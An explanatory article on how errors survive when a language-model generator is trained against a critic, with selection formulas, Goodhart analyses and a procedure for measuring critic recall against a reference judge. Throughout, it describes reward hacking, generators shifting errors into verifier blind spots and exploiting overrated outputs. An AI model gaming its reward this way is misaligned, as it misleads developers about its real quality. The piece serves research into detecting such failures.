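# Which errors survive when a generator is trained against a critic

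## What a critic does when a generator is trained against it

Developers of language models often use one model, the critic, to score or point out errors in answers written by another, the generator. When the critic's judgements determine which answers the generator learns from, errors that the critic detects become rare. Errors that it misses are not penalized, so they make up a growing share of the errors that remain.

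Suppose a model is being trained to write code. Given a prompt to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, it writes eight programs. A reviewing model reads each one, and a program earns a reward of 1 if the reviewer finds no bug and 0 if it finds one. Four programs are correct and pass. Three don't sort the list before taking the middle element, and the reviewer flags them. The eighth sorts the list, but when the length is even, it returns the upper of the two middle values instead of their average. The reviewer misses this bug, so the program passes.

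The training update then compares each program with the rest of its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, give the formula for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. Leaving out a small constant in the denominator, program *i* with reward *r*ᵢ receives the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

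The update makes a program more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Here the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the three unsorted programs get −1.29 each. The four correct programs and the one with the even-length bug each get +0.77, so the update treats the overlooked bug the same as a right answer. As Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. An exact judge would have given the buggy program a reward of 0 and, after recomputing the mean, an advantage of −1.

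The *catch rate* is the probability that the critic flags an error of a given type. In the example, it is close to 1 for the unsorted list and close to 0 for the even-length bug. The critic's recall is the average catch rate over all the errors in the current outputs, which is three in four here. Recall therefore depends on the generator as much as on the critic. Once the generator stops making the unsorted-list error, recall falls close to 0, even though the critic hasn't changed.

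The even-length bug is a *missed error*, an error in an output that the critic passes as correct. Many researchers call this a false positive, because the checker wrongly returns "correct". Code reviewers tend to use the same phrase for the opposite mistake, flagging correct code as wrong, so the term's meaning depends on the paper. Critics that are language models are prone to missed errors. In figures that Gupta and Joshi collect for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one such critic had a false-positive rate of 33.6%, while a rule-based checker passed no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the right ones.

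Graded scores make a worse case possible, in which an error scores higher than a correct answer. If the reviewer gave the even-length program 0.95 and the correct ones 0.85, perhaps because the faulty code is shorter and tidier, the update would favour the faulty program. Such an *overrated error* displaces correct answers, whereas a missed error persists alongside them.

None of this shows in the critic's own verdicts. Detecting it requires a *reference judge*, a stronger or exact source of verdicts that is never used in training. For example, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) plots the reward from the imperfect verifier used in training alongside the reward from an exact oracle. The gap between the two curves is the error that can't be seen from the training reward alone.

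### How verdicts reach the generator

A critic can output a written critique, a score, or a pass/fail verdict, and many output more than one. The critic in *DeepCritic* (2025) writes a critique of each step in a solution and then marks the step 1 or −1. In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) train a code critic that writes a short diagnosis and then a verdict, and they use the probability it assigns to "pass" as its score. In their experiments, putting the diagnosis before the verdict gave better-calibrated scores than reading a number directly off the model.

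In the median example, only the critic's score is used to update the generator. A bug that the critique mentions but the score doesn't penalize has no effect on the generator unless the text is also fed back. Cao and He feed it back after training. When the programs that the critic ranked highest all fail their tests, the coder gets the critique of the best-scoring failed program and tries again.

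The simplest way to train a generator against a critic is to discard the outputs the critic flags. The generator writes many candidates, the critic flags the faulty ones, and developers fine-tune the generator on the rest as though they were human demonstrations. A textbook chapter from Manning describes this as rejection sampling, with a reward model as the filter, and ranks it among the most used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning. The generator also trains on any faulty output the critic misses, with the same weight as a correct one.

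Another way to use a critic is to draw *n* samples and keep the one it scores highest. This best-of-*n* selection changes what users receive even without retraining the generator. Because only the top-scoring sample is kept, the method is sensitive to errors the critic overrates. An error present in 5% of samples appears at least once among sixteen candidates 56% of the time, and if the critic scores samples with that error above all others, one of them is selected whenever the error appears.

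The typical route is reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reduces it to sampling outputs, rating them with the reward model and updating the generator. Each update changes the distribution of the next outputs, so a small bias in the critic's ratings can compound over thousands of steps. Developers often use one critic for several routes. *CodeScaler* (2026), for instance, uses one code reward model for both reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* selection.

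Comparing the routes requires a measure of how far the verdicts have moved the generator. The usual measure is *KL divergence*. It is the average, over outputs that the trained generator writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the trained generator and its probability under the starting model. With natural logarithms, a KL divergence of 2 means that a typical output has become about seven times as probable. Two generators with the same KL divergence from the starting model can make very different errors.

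*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the score from the reward model used in training with the score from a "gold" reward model that stood in for the truth. Per unit of KL divergence, reinforcement learning both improved and over-optimized the outputs more slowly than best-of-*n* did. The relation between the two scores was similar for both methods, which suggests that switching methods does little to close the gap between the scores.

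By Goodhart's law, the harder training pushes a generator towards outputs the critic passes, the weaker a pass becomes as evidence that the output is right. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the extreme form, in which a higher score from the critic goes with lower true quality. The evidence can start to weaken well before that, while the generator is still improving.

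### Critics as aids to human judges

Critique models were first developed to help people. In the OpenAI study *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues worried that a model might learn to give answers that look good to a human evaluator but are systematically flawed. They fine-tuned language models on human demonstrations to point out flaws in summaries of short texts. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. In summaries that other people had written to mislead, they found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. Later work applied the idea to code, notably *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which describes OpenAI's CriticGPT and uses bugs that contractors inserted.

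Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model that can tell an answer is flawed can say what the flaw is. They trained the same model to write critiques and to answer yes or no to whether an answer contained any flaw. They then used each ability to choose between two answers. In one condition, they chose using the model's yes-or-no score. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and they chose based on whether a human, or an exact checker for the artificial tasks, found the critique valid and how severe the flaw was.

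Choosing outputs by the yes-or-no score worked better on summarization and on a logic task (finding values that satisfy a formula), while choosing by the written critiques worked better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap on summarization stayed about constant as models grew. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), the public summary of the work, took this to mean that models know about some problems "that they can't or don't articulate".

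"Know" may be too strong, because Saunders and colleagues point out that the score could rest on something other than the flaw, such as a careless annotator's writing style. Either way, a critic's text and its score can catch the same error at different rates, so auditing the critiques does not establish what the score rewards. The study also did not test the situation in the median example. Its models learned only by imitating demonstrations, which came from people for the summaries and from hand-coded programs for the artificial tasks. Saunders and colleagues say they do not know whether their encouraging trends would hold if both the answering and the critiquing model were trained with reinforcement learning.

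### Three models called "critic"

As Saunders and colleagues use the term, a critic writes critiques, which may be meant for a person to read and may never affect a training signal. In most work on reinforcement learning with checkers, the critic is whatever supplies the reward, and it need not write anything. Often one model does both jobs, as in *ExecuCritic*, but a result about the quality of critiques does not apply to the reward without a separate test.

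An older use of the word comes from actor-critic reinforcement learning, where the critic predicts how much reward an unfinished attempt will eventually earn. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, train one. Their generator refines a whole answer over several steps, and a program checks the finished text. The critic looks at a half-refined answer and estimates the probability that the finished text will pass:

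*V*(*s*) = E[*R* | *s*]

where *s* is the unfinished state and *R* is the checker's verdict, 0 or 1. Han and colleagues refit this critic on fresh outputs as the generator changes, because the probability of success from a given state changes with it.

This staleness is a different problem from missing bugs. A perfect value predictor would reproduce every mistake of the checker behind it, since it predicts the checker's verdict. Evidence that value predictors need constant updating is therefore weak evidence about missed errors. The two problems are not fully separate in this system, however, because Han and colleagues push the generator directly towards states with a higher predicted value, so errors in the prediction can steer it too.

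Papers mix these terms in practice. *AudioRSI* (2026) uses the term "actor–critic loop" for a model that reasons about sound recordings and critiques its own reasoning. Its critic is closer to the reviewer in the median example than to a value predictor.

### Two ways a critic falls behind

A generator's errors can become harder for a critic to catch simply because the generator gets better at the task. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen models judge one another's answers without training any of them against the judges. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes, while strong ones made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. Because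 the study compared different models rather than one model as it trained, it shows that more skilled generators make errors that are harder to catch, but not how quickly this happens during training.

The other way is selection by the critic itself. In a controlled experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the verifier wrongly accepted numerical answers within a certain interval around the truth. During training the false-positive rate rose close to 1, meaning that the verifier came to accept nearly every wrong answer. Its rule had stayed the same, but the generator's errors had shifted into the interval it accepted. Gupta and Joshi describe a starker case from arithmetic tasks, one that growing skill cannot explain. A generator trained against a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" ended up with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker.

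These two causes call for different repairs. If the generator has outgrown the critic, a more capable critic should help, and other critics of similar ability will also have trouble. If the critic's verdicts selected the errors, an equally capable critic with different blind spots may catch them easily. A real training run usually involves both causes, and much of the evidence does not separate them. According to *AudioRSI*, a frozen critic's signal becomes less informative as the generator improves, and a run with a frozen external judge did end below the run with the self-critic. But the two runs differed both in which critic they used and in whether it stayed frozen, and the frozen-judge run had nearly caught up around step 5,000 before it leveled off.

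Production systems show the same ambiguity. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's code reviewer, which shares an underlying model with the code generator Codex. The team keeps the deployed reviewer separate from the automated checks that reward the generator in training, partly because a generator that over-optimizes for those checks may learn habits that harm later review. On a set of known bugs, the reviewer found a smaller share in Codex-written code than in human-written code. In everyday use, authors changed their code after 46% of its comments on changes written wholly by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written changes.

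That difference could come from Codex's greater skill, from selection by related checks during training, or from blind spots that the generator and reviewer share because they are the same model. Trębacz and colleagues judge that the reviewer has so far been similarly effective on both kinds of code, but they acknowledge having no clean, direct way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

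## Predicting which errors will survive

Two critics that each catch 74% of a generator's errors before training can leave it with very different errors afterward, depending on how evenly each critic's misses are spread across kinds of error. A selection model from evolutionary biology gives a formula for how much a critic's recall falls with each round of filtering.

### Error types and catch rates

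We can sort the generator's outputs into types so that the critic flags every output of a type with the same probability. Type *i* starts as a share *p*ᵢ of all outputs and has catch rate *c*ᵢ. Correct outputs form their own type, and we assume at first that the critic never flags them. In the median example, the unsorted list and the even-length bug are two error types.

When developers discard the flagged outputs, a fraction 1 − *c*ᵢ of each type remains. The new shares are

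*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ(1 − *c*ⱼ)

where the denominator only rescales them to add up to 1. If developers fine-tune the generator on the survivors, it reproduces their proportions, and the same critic filters its new outputs, then the factor applies again. After *k* rounds it is (1 − *c*ᵢ)ᵏ.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works more smoothly. Suppose each flag subtracts one point from the generator's reward, and training maximizes the mean reward minus *b* times the KL divergence from the starting model, where *b* is the KL weight. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that the optimal distribution is the starting one with each output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/*b*) and then rescaled. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the same formula for language models and interprets it as Bayesian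 updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. An output of type *i* has an expected reward of −*c*ᵢ, so training multiplies the type's share by exp(−*c*ᵢ/*b*) before rescaling. A smaller *b* lets the generator move further from the starting model, so 1/*b* measures optimization pressure.

Running *k* filtering passes has almost the same effect as KL training at 1/*b* = *k* on errors the critic seldom catches, but filtering leaves far fewer of the errors the critic usually catches. At a catch rate of 0.9, four passes leave one in 10,000 errors, whereas KL training at 1/*b* = 4 leaves about one in 37.

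### Why recall falls

Consider only the wrong outputs, and let *q*ᵢ be the share of them that belongs to type *i*. The critic's recall is then *m* = Σ *q*ᵢ*c*ᵢ. A filtering pass changes each share to *q*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ)/(1 − *m*), so recall on the surviving errors is

*m*′ = Σ *q*ᵢ*c*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ) / (1 − *m*) = (*m* − Σ *q*ᵢ*c*ᵢ²) / (1 − *m*)

Subtracting this from *m* gives the loss:

*m* − *m*′ = (Σ *q*ᵢ*c*ᵢ² − *m*²) / (1 − *m*) = Var(*c*) / (1 − *m*)

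Here Var(*c*) is the variance of catch rates among the errors present before the pass. A variance is never negative, so filtering with a fixed critic cannot raise the critic's recall, and it lowers recall whenever the critic catches some types of error more often than others.

A version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection applies here, with an error's fitness defined as its chance of passing the critic, 1 − *c*. *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (2021) proves the discrete form, in which one round of selection raises mean fitness by the variance of fitness divided by mean fitness.

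For KL training, write *s* for 1/*b*. As *s* grows, each error type's share changes at the rate −*q*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − *m*), so types that the critic catches more often than average shrink and the others grow. Multiplying by *c*ᵢ and summing gives

d*m*/d*s* = −Var(*c*)

Recall falls at a rate equal to the variance of catch rates among the remaining errors. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) points out that mean fitness in general changes for two reasons, selection and changes in the fitnesses. With a fixed critic and constant catch rates, only selection operates. Retraining the critic changes the catch rates, which adds the second effect.

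If a critic is equally good at catching every type of error, the variance is zero and its recall stays the same throughout training. Each pass removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO with such a critic, whose mistakes are uniform random noise. In their model, errors die out as long as the critic passes correct outputs more often than wrong ones, and the noise affects only how long this takes. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificial noise in the rewards, accuracy switched from rising to falling at about the predicted threshold.

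A deterministic critic is the opposite extreme. It always gives the same output the same verdict, so every catch rate is 0 or 1. The variance is then *m*(1 − *m*), and the formula gives a loss of *m*, the critic's entire recall. One filtering pass removes every error the critic can catch, so a second pass removes nothing. This happens even if the critic has the same recall on every topic. If it catches 74% of sorting bugs and 74% of indexing bugs, there are bugs of each kind that it always catches and others that it never catches. KL training reduces recall more gradually, because it multiplies the weight of caught errors by exp(−1/*b*) rather than removing them. At 1/*b* = 4, a recall of 74% falls to about 5%.

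### A worked example

Suppose 85% of a generator's outputs are correct, 10% contain type A errors, 4% contain type B errors, and 1% contain type C errors. The critic's catch rate is 0.9 for type A, 0.5 for type B, and 0.05 for type C. The critic never flags a correct output, and its verdicts on successive passes are independent given the error type.

At the start, the critic catches 0.09 + 0.02 + 0.0005 = 0.1105 of the 0.15 that is wrong, a recall of 74%. One pass leaves 0.01 of type A, 0.02 of type B and 0.0095 of type C, along with the 0.85 that is correct. Errors now make up 0.0395 out of 0.8895, or 4.4%, and the critic would catch 49% of them. The formula gives the same loss in recall, since dividing the initial variance of catch rates, 0.064, by 1 − 0.737 gives 24 percentage points.

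| Filtering passes | Wrong outputs | Recall on remaining errors | Outputs the critic would flag next | Type C among errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 74% | 11% | 7% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 49% | 2.2% | 24% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 32% | 0.73% | 45% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 16% | 0.19% | 76% |

The outputs improve with every pass, but the critic becomes less informative. If the critic raises no false alarms, an output's odds of being wrong are multiplied by 1 − *m* when it passes. The first pass therefore cuts those odds by 74%, but a fifth would cut them by only 16%. The flag rate also overstates the progress, falling 57-fold over four passes while the true error rate falls 12-fold.

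Almost all of the improvement comes from types A and B. Type C falls only from 1% of outputs to 0.95% after four passes. It rises to 1.07% after the first pass, because the critic discards 11% of all outputs but only 5% of those with type C errors. A critic with the same 74% recall spread evenly over the three types would have left 0.08% of outputs wrong after four passes, about a fifteenth as many as this critic leaves.

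The same algebra applies to any property of the outputs. A pass changes the property's average by its covariance with the chance of passing, divided by the average chance of passing. Average correctness therefore rises, because correctness correlates positively with passing, while the average catch rate falls because it correlates negatively. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) gives a similar condition for models repeatedly retrained on their own filtered outputs. The reward that users experience is sure to rise when it correlates positively with the reward behind the filter, and it may oscillate otherwise. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) adds that the variance of the reward vanishes as such a loop continues. In the worked example, the remaining errors also become more alike, and recall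 levels off at 5%, the catch rate of type C.

Under KL training, recall in the example is 56% at 1/*b* = 2, 34% at 4 and 7% at 10. The decline steepens at first because the variance among errors rises from 0.064 before training to 0.107 at 1/*b* = 2. The variance rises because type A, which initially makes up two thirds of the errors, no longer dominates. A check early in training can therefore make a critic look more durable than it is.

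The loss in recall after one pass can be estimated by getting two independent verdicts from the critic on each wrong output and measuring the correlation between them, ρ. In this model ρ = Var(*c*)/(*m*(1 − *m*)), so recall after one pass is *m*(1 − ρ). In the example ρ is 0.33, which matches the one-third fall in recall. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, uses this correlation to develop the theory of repeated checks and shows that two verdicts per output are enough to estimate ρ, provided the outputs are the generator's own errors.

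Ignoring the correlation leads to a large underestimate of how many errors survive. In an example Han calculates, half the outputs are wrong, the critic misses 30% of errors on average, and ρ is 0.3. If all errors were equally catchable, 0.24% of the outputs surviving five passes would be wrong, but the true figure is 4.7%. When catch rates range continuously down to zero, errors decline as a power of the number of passes instead of exponentially. If the critic can never catch some errors, those errors remain however many passes are run. Han tested the estimates only on simulated verdicts.

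### Errors that survive and errors that grow

Type C errors survive because the critic rarely penalizes them, but they never score higher than correct outputs. Even if the critic never caught them, they would make up at most 0.01/0.86, or 1.2%, of outputs once all the other errors were gone.

The next example adds an overrated error, type D, which the critic scores one point above a correct answer. Type D replaces some of the correct answers and makes up 0.01% of the starting outputs. KL training multiplies its share by exp(1/*b*) before rescaling. At 1/*b* = 4 that factor is 55, and type D makes up about 0.6% of outputs. At 1/*b* = 10 the factor is 22,000, and type D makes up about 72% of outputs, leaving 28% correct. Between these two settings, the KL divergence from the starting model rises from 0.14 to 6.1.

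In this example, 1/*b* = 4 happens to be close to the best place to stop, because the total share of wrong outputs reaches its minimum of 2.5% there. Beyond that point, type D errors grow faster than the other errors shrink. The mean score rises throughout.

An overrated type with starting share *p* and bonus *u* draws level with the correct outputs when

1/*b* = ln(*p*correct / *p*) / *u*

For type D this is about 9. Doubling the bonus would halve that figure, and making the error ten times rarer would add only 2.3 to it. Rarity therefore gives little protection. It also makes the error hard to find in advance, because a random sample of 1,000 outputs from the starting model has a 90% chance of containing no type D error.

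Under pass/fail filtering, type D would behave like any other missed error and make up 0.012% of outputs after four passes. Its share can grow only if the critic gives graded scores or favours it for some other reason.

Experiments show both patterns. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tracked code generators as they trained with incomplete tests that passed some wrong programs. The share of rewarded wrong programs stayed flat in two of the three families of runs and declined in the third. The study describes these errors as "selected, not taught". This is how type C behaves, even though in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so all the positive advantage went to errors. The share might still grow in longer runs.

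Errors that a generator can learn to produce at will behave more like type D. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also tested verifiers that wrongly rewarded particular behaviours. The damage depended mainly on how often the behaviour appeared before training and how well it aligned with the true reward. In one case, the verifier accepted numbers within an interval around the right answer. Halving the interval so that it lay on only one side of the answer lowered the initial false-positive rate but led to worse results. The one-sided interval rewarded consistent over- or underestimation.

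Gupta and Joshi divide checker errors in a similar way in their survey. Random errors mostly slow learning down. Errors that the generator can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that depend on the input but that the generator cannot trigger cause a gradual loss of accuracy or bounded damage.

### When rare outputs earn enormous scores

Type D had a fixed bonus of 1. Many reward models output scores with no fixed upper limit, so rarer errors could earn ever larger bonuses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, NeurIPS 2024) examines whether a KL penalty still protects the generator in that case. It defines the score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the output's true utility and *X* is the critic's error.

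The answer turns on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every *t* > 0,

e^(*tx*) · Pr(*X* > *x*) → ∞ as *x* → ∞

In the selection model, with *t* = 1/*b*, the left side is the starting share of outputs overrated by more than *x*, multiplied by the least weight that KL training gives an error of that size. When the tails are heavy, some errors are overrated enough to make up for their rarity, however large *b* is.

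Kwa and colleagues proved that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target *M* and any ε > 0 there is a generator with a mean score above *M* and a KL divergence from the starting model below ε. If true utility is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from the critic's errors, the result can be what they call catastrophic Goodhart, in which the score goes to infinity as the KL divergence goes to zero, while utility ends up no higher than the starting model's.

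The proof takes all outputs that score above a high threshold *t* and raises their combined probability to *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*. This adds at least about *c* to the mean score. The KL divergence is at most about (*c*/*t*) · ln(1/Pr(*U* > *t*)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence approaches zero as *t* rises.

Suppose the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³. Giving scores above 10,000 a combined probability of 0.1% adds at least 10 to the mean score, while the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02. If the chance were e^(−*t*) instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10. A generator that exploits the heavy tail behaves like the starting model 99.9% of the time and produces a vastly overrated output the other 0.1%.

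Light tails rule this out, because a small KL divergence then allows only a small gain in score. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if *V* and *X* are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then utility grows without limit as *b* goes to zero. Without independence, this can fail even when the critic's error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. In their example, the error is large for outputs of middling quality and zero for the rest. The highest scores then go to middling outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores, and utility stops improving.

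In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also prove that the tail of the error determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and adds a benign form, in which the true goal keeps rising while its correlation with the measure falls to zero. The example with types A to C resembles the benign form, since the outputs improve while the verdicts lose their value.

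Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, but were ambiguous on random text. The other, smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly normal. An adversarial search for high-scoring inputs found nothing extreme. Producing the best of these inputs 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the mean score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts, so it cannot exclude heavy tails.

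A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but an overrated error can still spread to most outputs. In the type D example, every expected reward lies between −1 and 1, yet 72% of outputs end up with that error. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and utility, more than heavy tails, explains the over-optimization measured in earlier scaling experiments.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

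Real critics also flag some correct outputs. If the critic flags a fraction *f* of them at random, one pass multiplies the odds of an error by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *f*). Filtering therefore helps only while the critic's recall, *m*, exceeds *f*, the same condition that Rad and colleagues found for GRPO. If the critic catches every type of error at the same rate, this condition holds throughout training or not at all. When catch rates differ between types, recall falls as the easily caught errors are removed, and the condition can fail partway through training. In the worked example with *f* = 10%, recall after six passes is 8.5%, so a seventh pass would discard correct outputs at a higher rate than wrong ones. Han calculates a case in which correct outputs also vary in how easily they pass. The share of survivors that are correct peaks at 79% after five passes and drops to 62% after twenty.

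The harm from false alarms also depends on how the verdicts are used to train the generator. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), removing three quarters of the correct solutions before rejection sampling had no detectable effect, presumably because the remaining correct solutions could take their place. Adding false positives at the 25% setting lowered held-out performance by 1.6 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, where a false alarm penalizes a correct answer, masking a quarter of the correct answers cut the generator's own score under the uncorrupted verifier from 0.70 to 0.61.

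The KL formula describes the best possible endpoint, which training may not reach. A generator can learn only from outputs it samples, so an error with zero starting probability never appears. A group of eight samples has a 0.08% chance of containing a type D error, so the error may go unrewarded for a long time before a few samples happen to contain it and it starts to spread. In the GRPO model of Rad and colleagues, the share of wrong outputs, *p*, changes at a rate proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*)², apart from a noise term, so rare errors grow or shrink slowly.

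The path training takes also matters for errors the critic misses. In the formula, an error that the critic never catches keeps a constant ratio to the correct outputs, because both earn the same reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that this holds for natural-gradient ascent, a method that adjusts for the shape of the space of distributions, but not for ordinary gradient ascent. Rad and colleagues find that when there are several correct ways of answering a prompt, GRPO tends towards the one that was most common at the start. If the same is true of everything the critic passes, a missed error would fade on prompts where a correct answer was more common at the start and take over on prompts where the error was more common. These changes could offset each other, leaving the error's average share over all prompts constant.

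The model also assumes that correcting one type of error affects the others only through rescaling. Neural networks do not learn that way. A generator that stops making a flagged mistake may start making a similar one that the critic misses. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, for example, wrong numerical answers moved into the interval that the verifier accepted. Learning to avoid flagged errors can also make the generator more competent in general and so remove unflagged errors.

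Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, add this second effect to a model with just two kinds of error, caught and missed. A teacher supplies right answers wherever the verifier rejects the student's. For each unit by which caught errors shrink, missed errors shrink by γ, which gives

final missed errors = initial missed errors − γ × initial caught errors

They tested the equation on a simulated ten-way classification task, with a verifier that approved everything in one region of the inputs. Missed errors fell from 33% of outputs to 25%, although the training data never included corrections for that region. The fitted γ was 0.83. When the student also trained on its own accepted answers, including the wrong ones, missed errors fell only to 30%. That variant is closer to fine-tuning on outputs that pass a filter.

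A γ of 0.83 cannot apply to the worked example. The first pass removes nine percentage points of type A errors, and 0.83 times nine is about 7.5 points, more than types B and C combined. Rajput and colleagues say their simulated student generalizes readily, and they do not claim that the figure applies to language models.

Their experiments with real models had the opposite result. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter student on a teacher's answers to grade-school math problems the student had failed made it worse. Over the rounds, 14% to 32% of the answers that reached users were wrong, compared with about 13% without training, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. This was a single training run, and the researchers attribute the damage to training on the hardest and least familiar examples. Filtering alone could not have caused it, because in the model that assumes no overrated errors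 or false alarms, filtering can only lower the share of wrong outputs.

Zhou and colleagues found that catch rates can also change with the generator's ability. In a similar comparison without training, Rajput and colleagues' verifier missed 12% of the wrong answers from a student with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from a student with 14 billion. If the same happens as one generator improves during training, recall would fall faster than the variance formula predicts, and it would fall even for a critic that started out equally good at catching every type of error.

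## Measuring how much the critic now misses

Developers can measure how far a critic's recall has fallen by scoring the same outputs with both the critic and a reference judge at several points in training. They have to choose the reference judge before training starts and keep its verdicts from influencing the generator, even indirectly. A team that picks the best of ten runs by the reference score, or rewrites the critic's prompt whenever the two judges disagree, is selecting for errors that the reference also misses.

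The team saves copies of the generator, called checkpoints, before training and at regular intervals during it. Each checkpoint answers the same held-out prompts under the same sampling settings. The outputs must be collected before the critic filters them, because a filtered set would contain only outputs the critic had passed. The reference judge must also score the outputs that the critic passes, since the missed errors are among them.

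Both judges get the same prompt, output and grading instructions, so that any disagreement comes from the judges themselves. The critic's recall at a checkpoint is then

recall = outputs that both judges reject / outputs that the reference rejects

Recall measures how well the critic still filters errors. To show what the latest stretch of training has rewarded, an evaluation should also report the share of newly passing cases that the reference rejects. A case is newly passing if the critic rejected it at the previous checkpoint and passes it at this one. If 200 cases newly pass and the reference rejects 80 of them, 40% of the latest apparent progress is wrong.

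### Why the original test set cannot show the decline

A fixed critic gives a fixed test set the same verdicts before and after training, apart from random variation. In the worked example with error types A to C, the critic's recall would stay at 74% on a test set drawn from the starting generator, while its recall on the errors the generator actually makes falls to 16% after four filtering passes.

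Testing on fresh outputs doesn't help if the team reports accuracy instead of recall. In the same example, the critic judges 96% of the starting outputs correctly and 99% of the outputs after four passes. Its accuracy rises because almost all the outputs are now correct and it passes them.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, found that researchers validate a verifier by measuring its agreement with human labels, the performance of the policy it trains, or its behaviour under reward hacking. Of these, only agreement on a fixed set of labels involves no optimization against the verifier.

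Testing a critic before training has some value as a screen. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training against judges with at most 81% accuracy made a generator worse than when it started, while training against judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. But they also cite a reward model that resisted gradient-based attacks and still failed when a generator was trained against it. They recommend measuring the critic's error rates on the generator's outputs at the start and end of training.

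### An experiment with rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed most of this procedure at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. In their setting, each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". The critic marks each criterion as met or not met. All the weights in their training data are positive, so the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the critic marks as met:

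reward = Σ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the critic marks it as met and 0 otherwise. The general formula also allows negative weights for undesirable properties, and a response earns credit for avoiding them.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak critic or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. The four runs used the same hyperparameters. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference and never supplied a reward. Every 25 training steps, the critic and the panel graded answers to the same 300 test prompts in each domain.

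The study's main measure is the *exploitation rate*, a weighted version of the share of newly won credit that the reference rejects:

exploitation rate(*t*) = Σ *w* · *N*(*t*) · *J*(*t*) / Σ *w* · *N*(*t*)

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. *N*(*t*) is 1 if the critic credits the criterion at checkpoint *t* but did not credit it at the previous checkpoint. *J*(*t*) is 1 if all three panel members reject it at checkpoint *t*. The rate is 0 if the panel unanimously rejects none of the newly credited criteria, and 1 if it unanimously rejects all of them.

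| Domain | Critic | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

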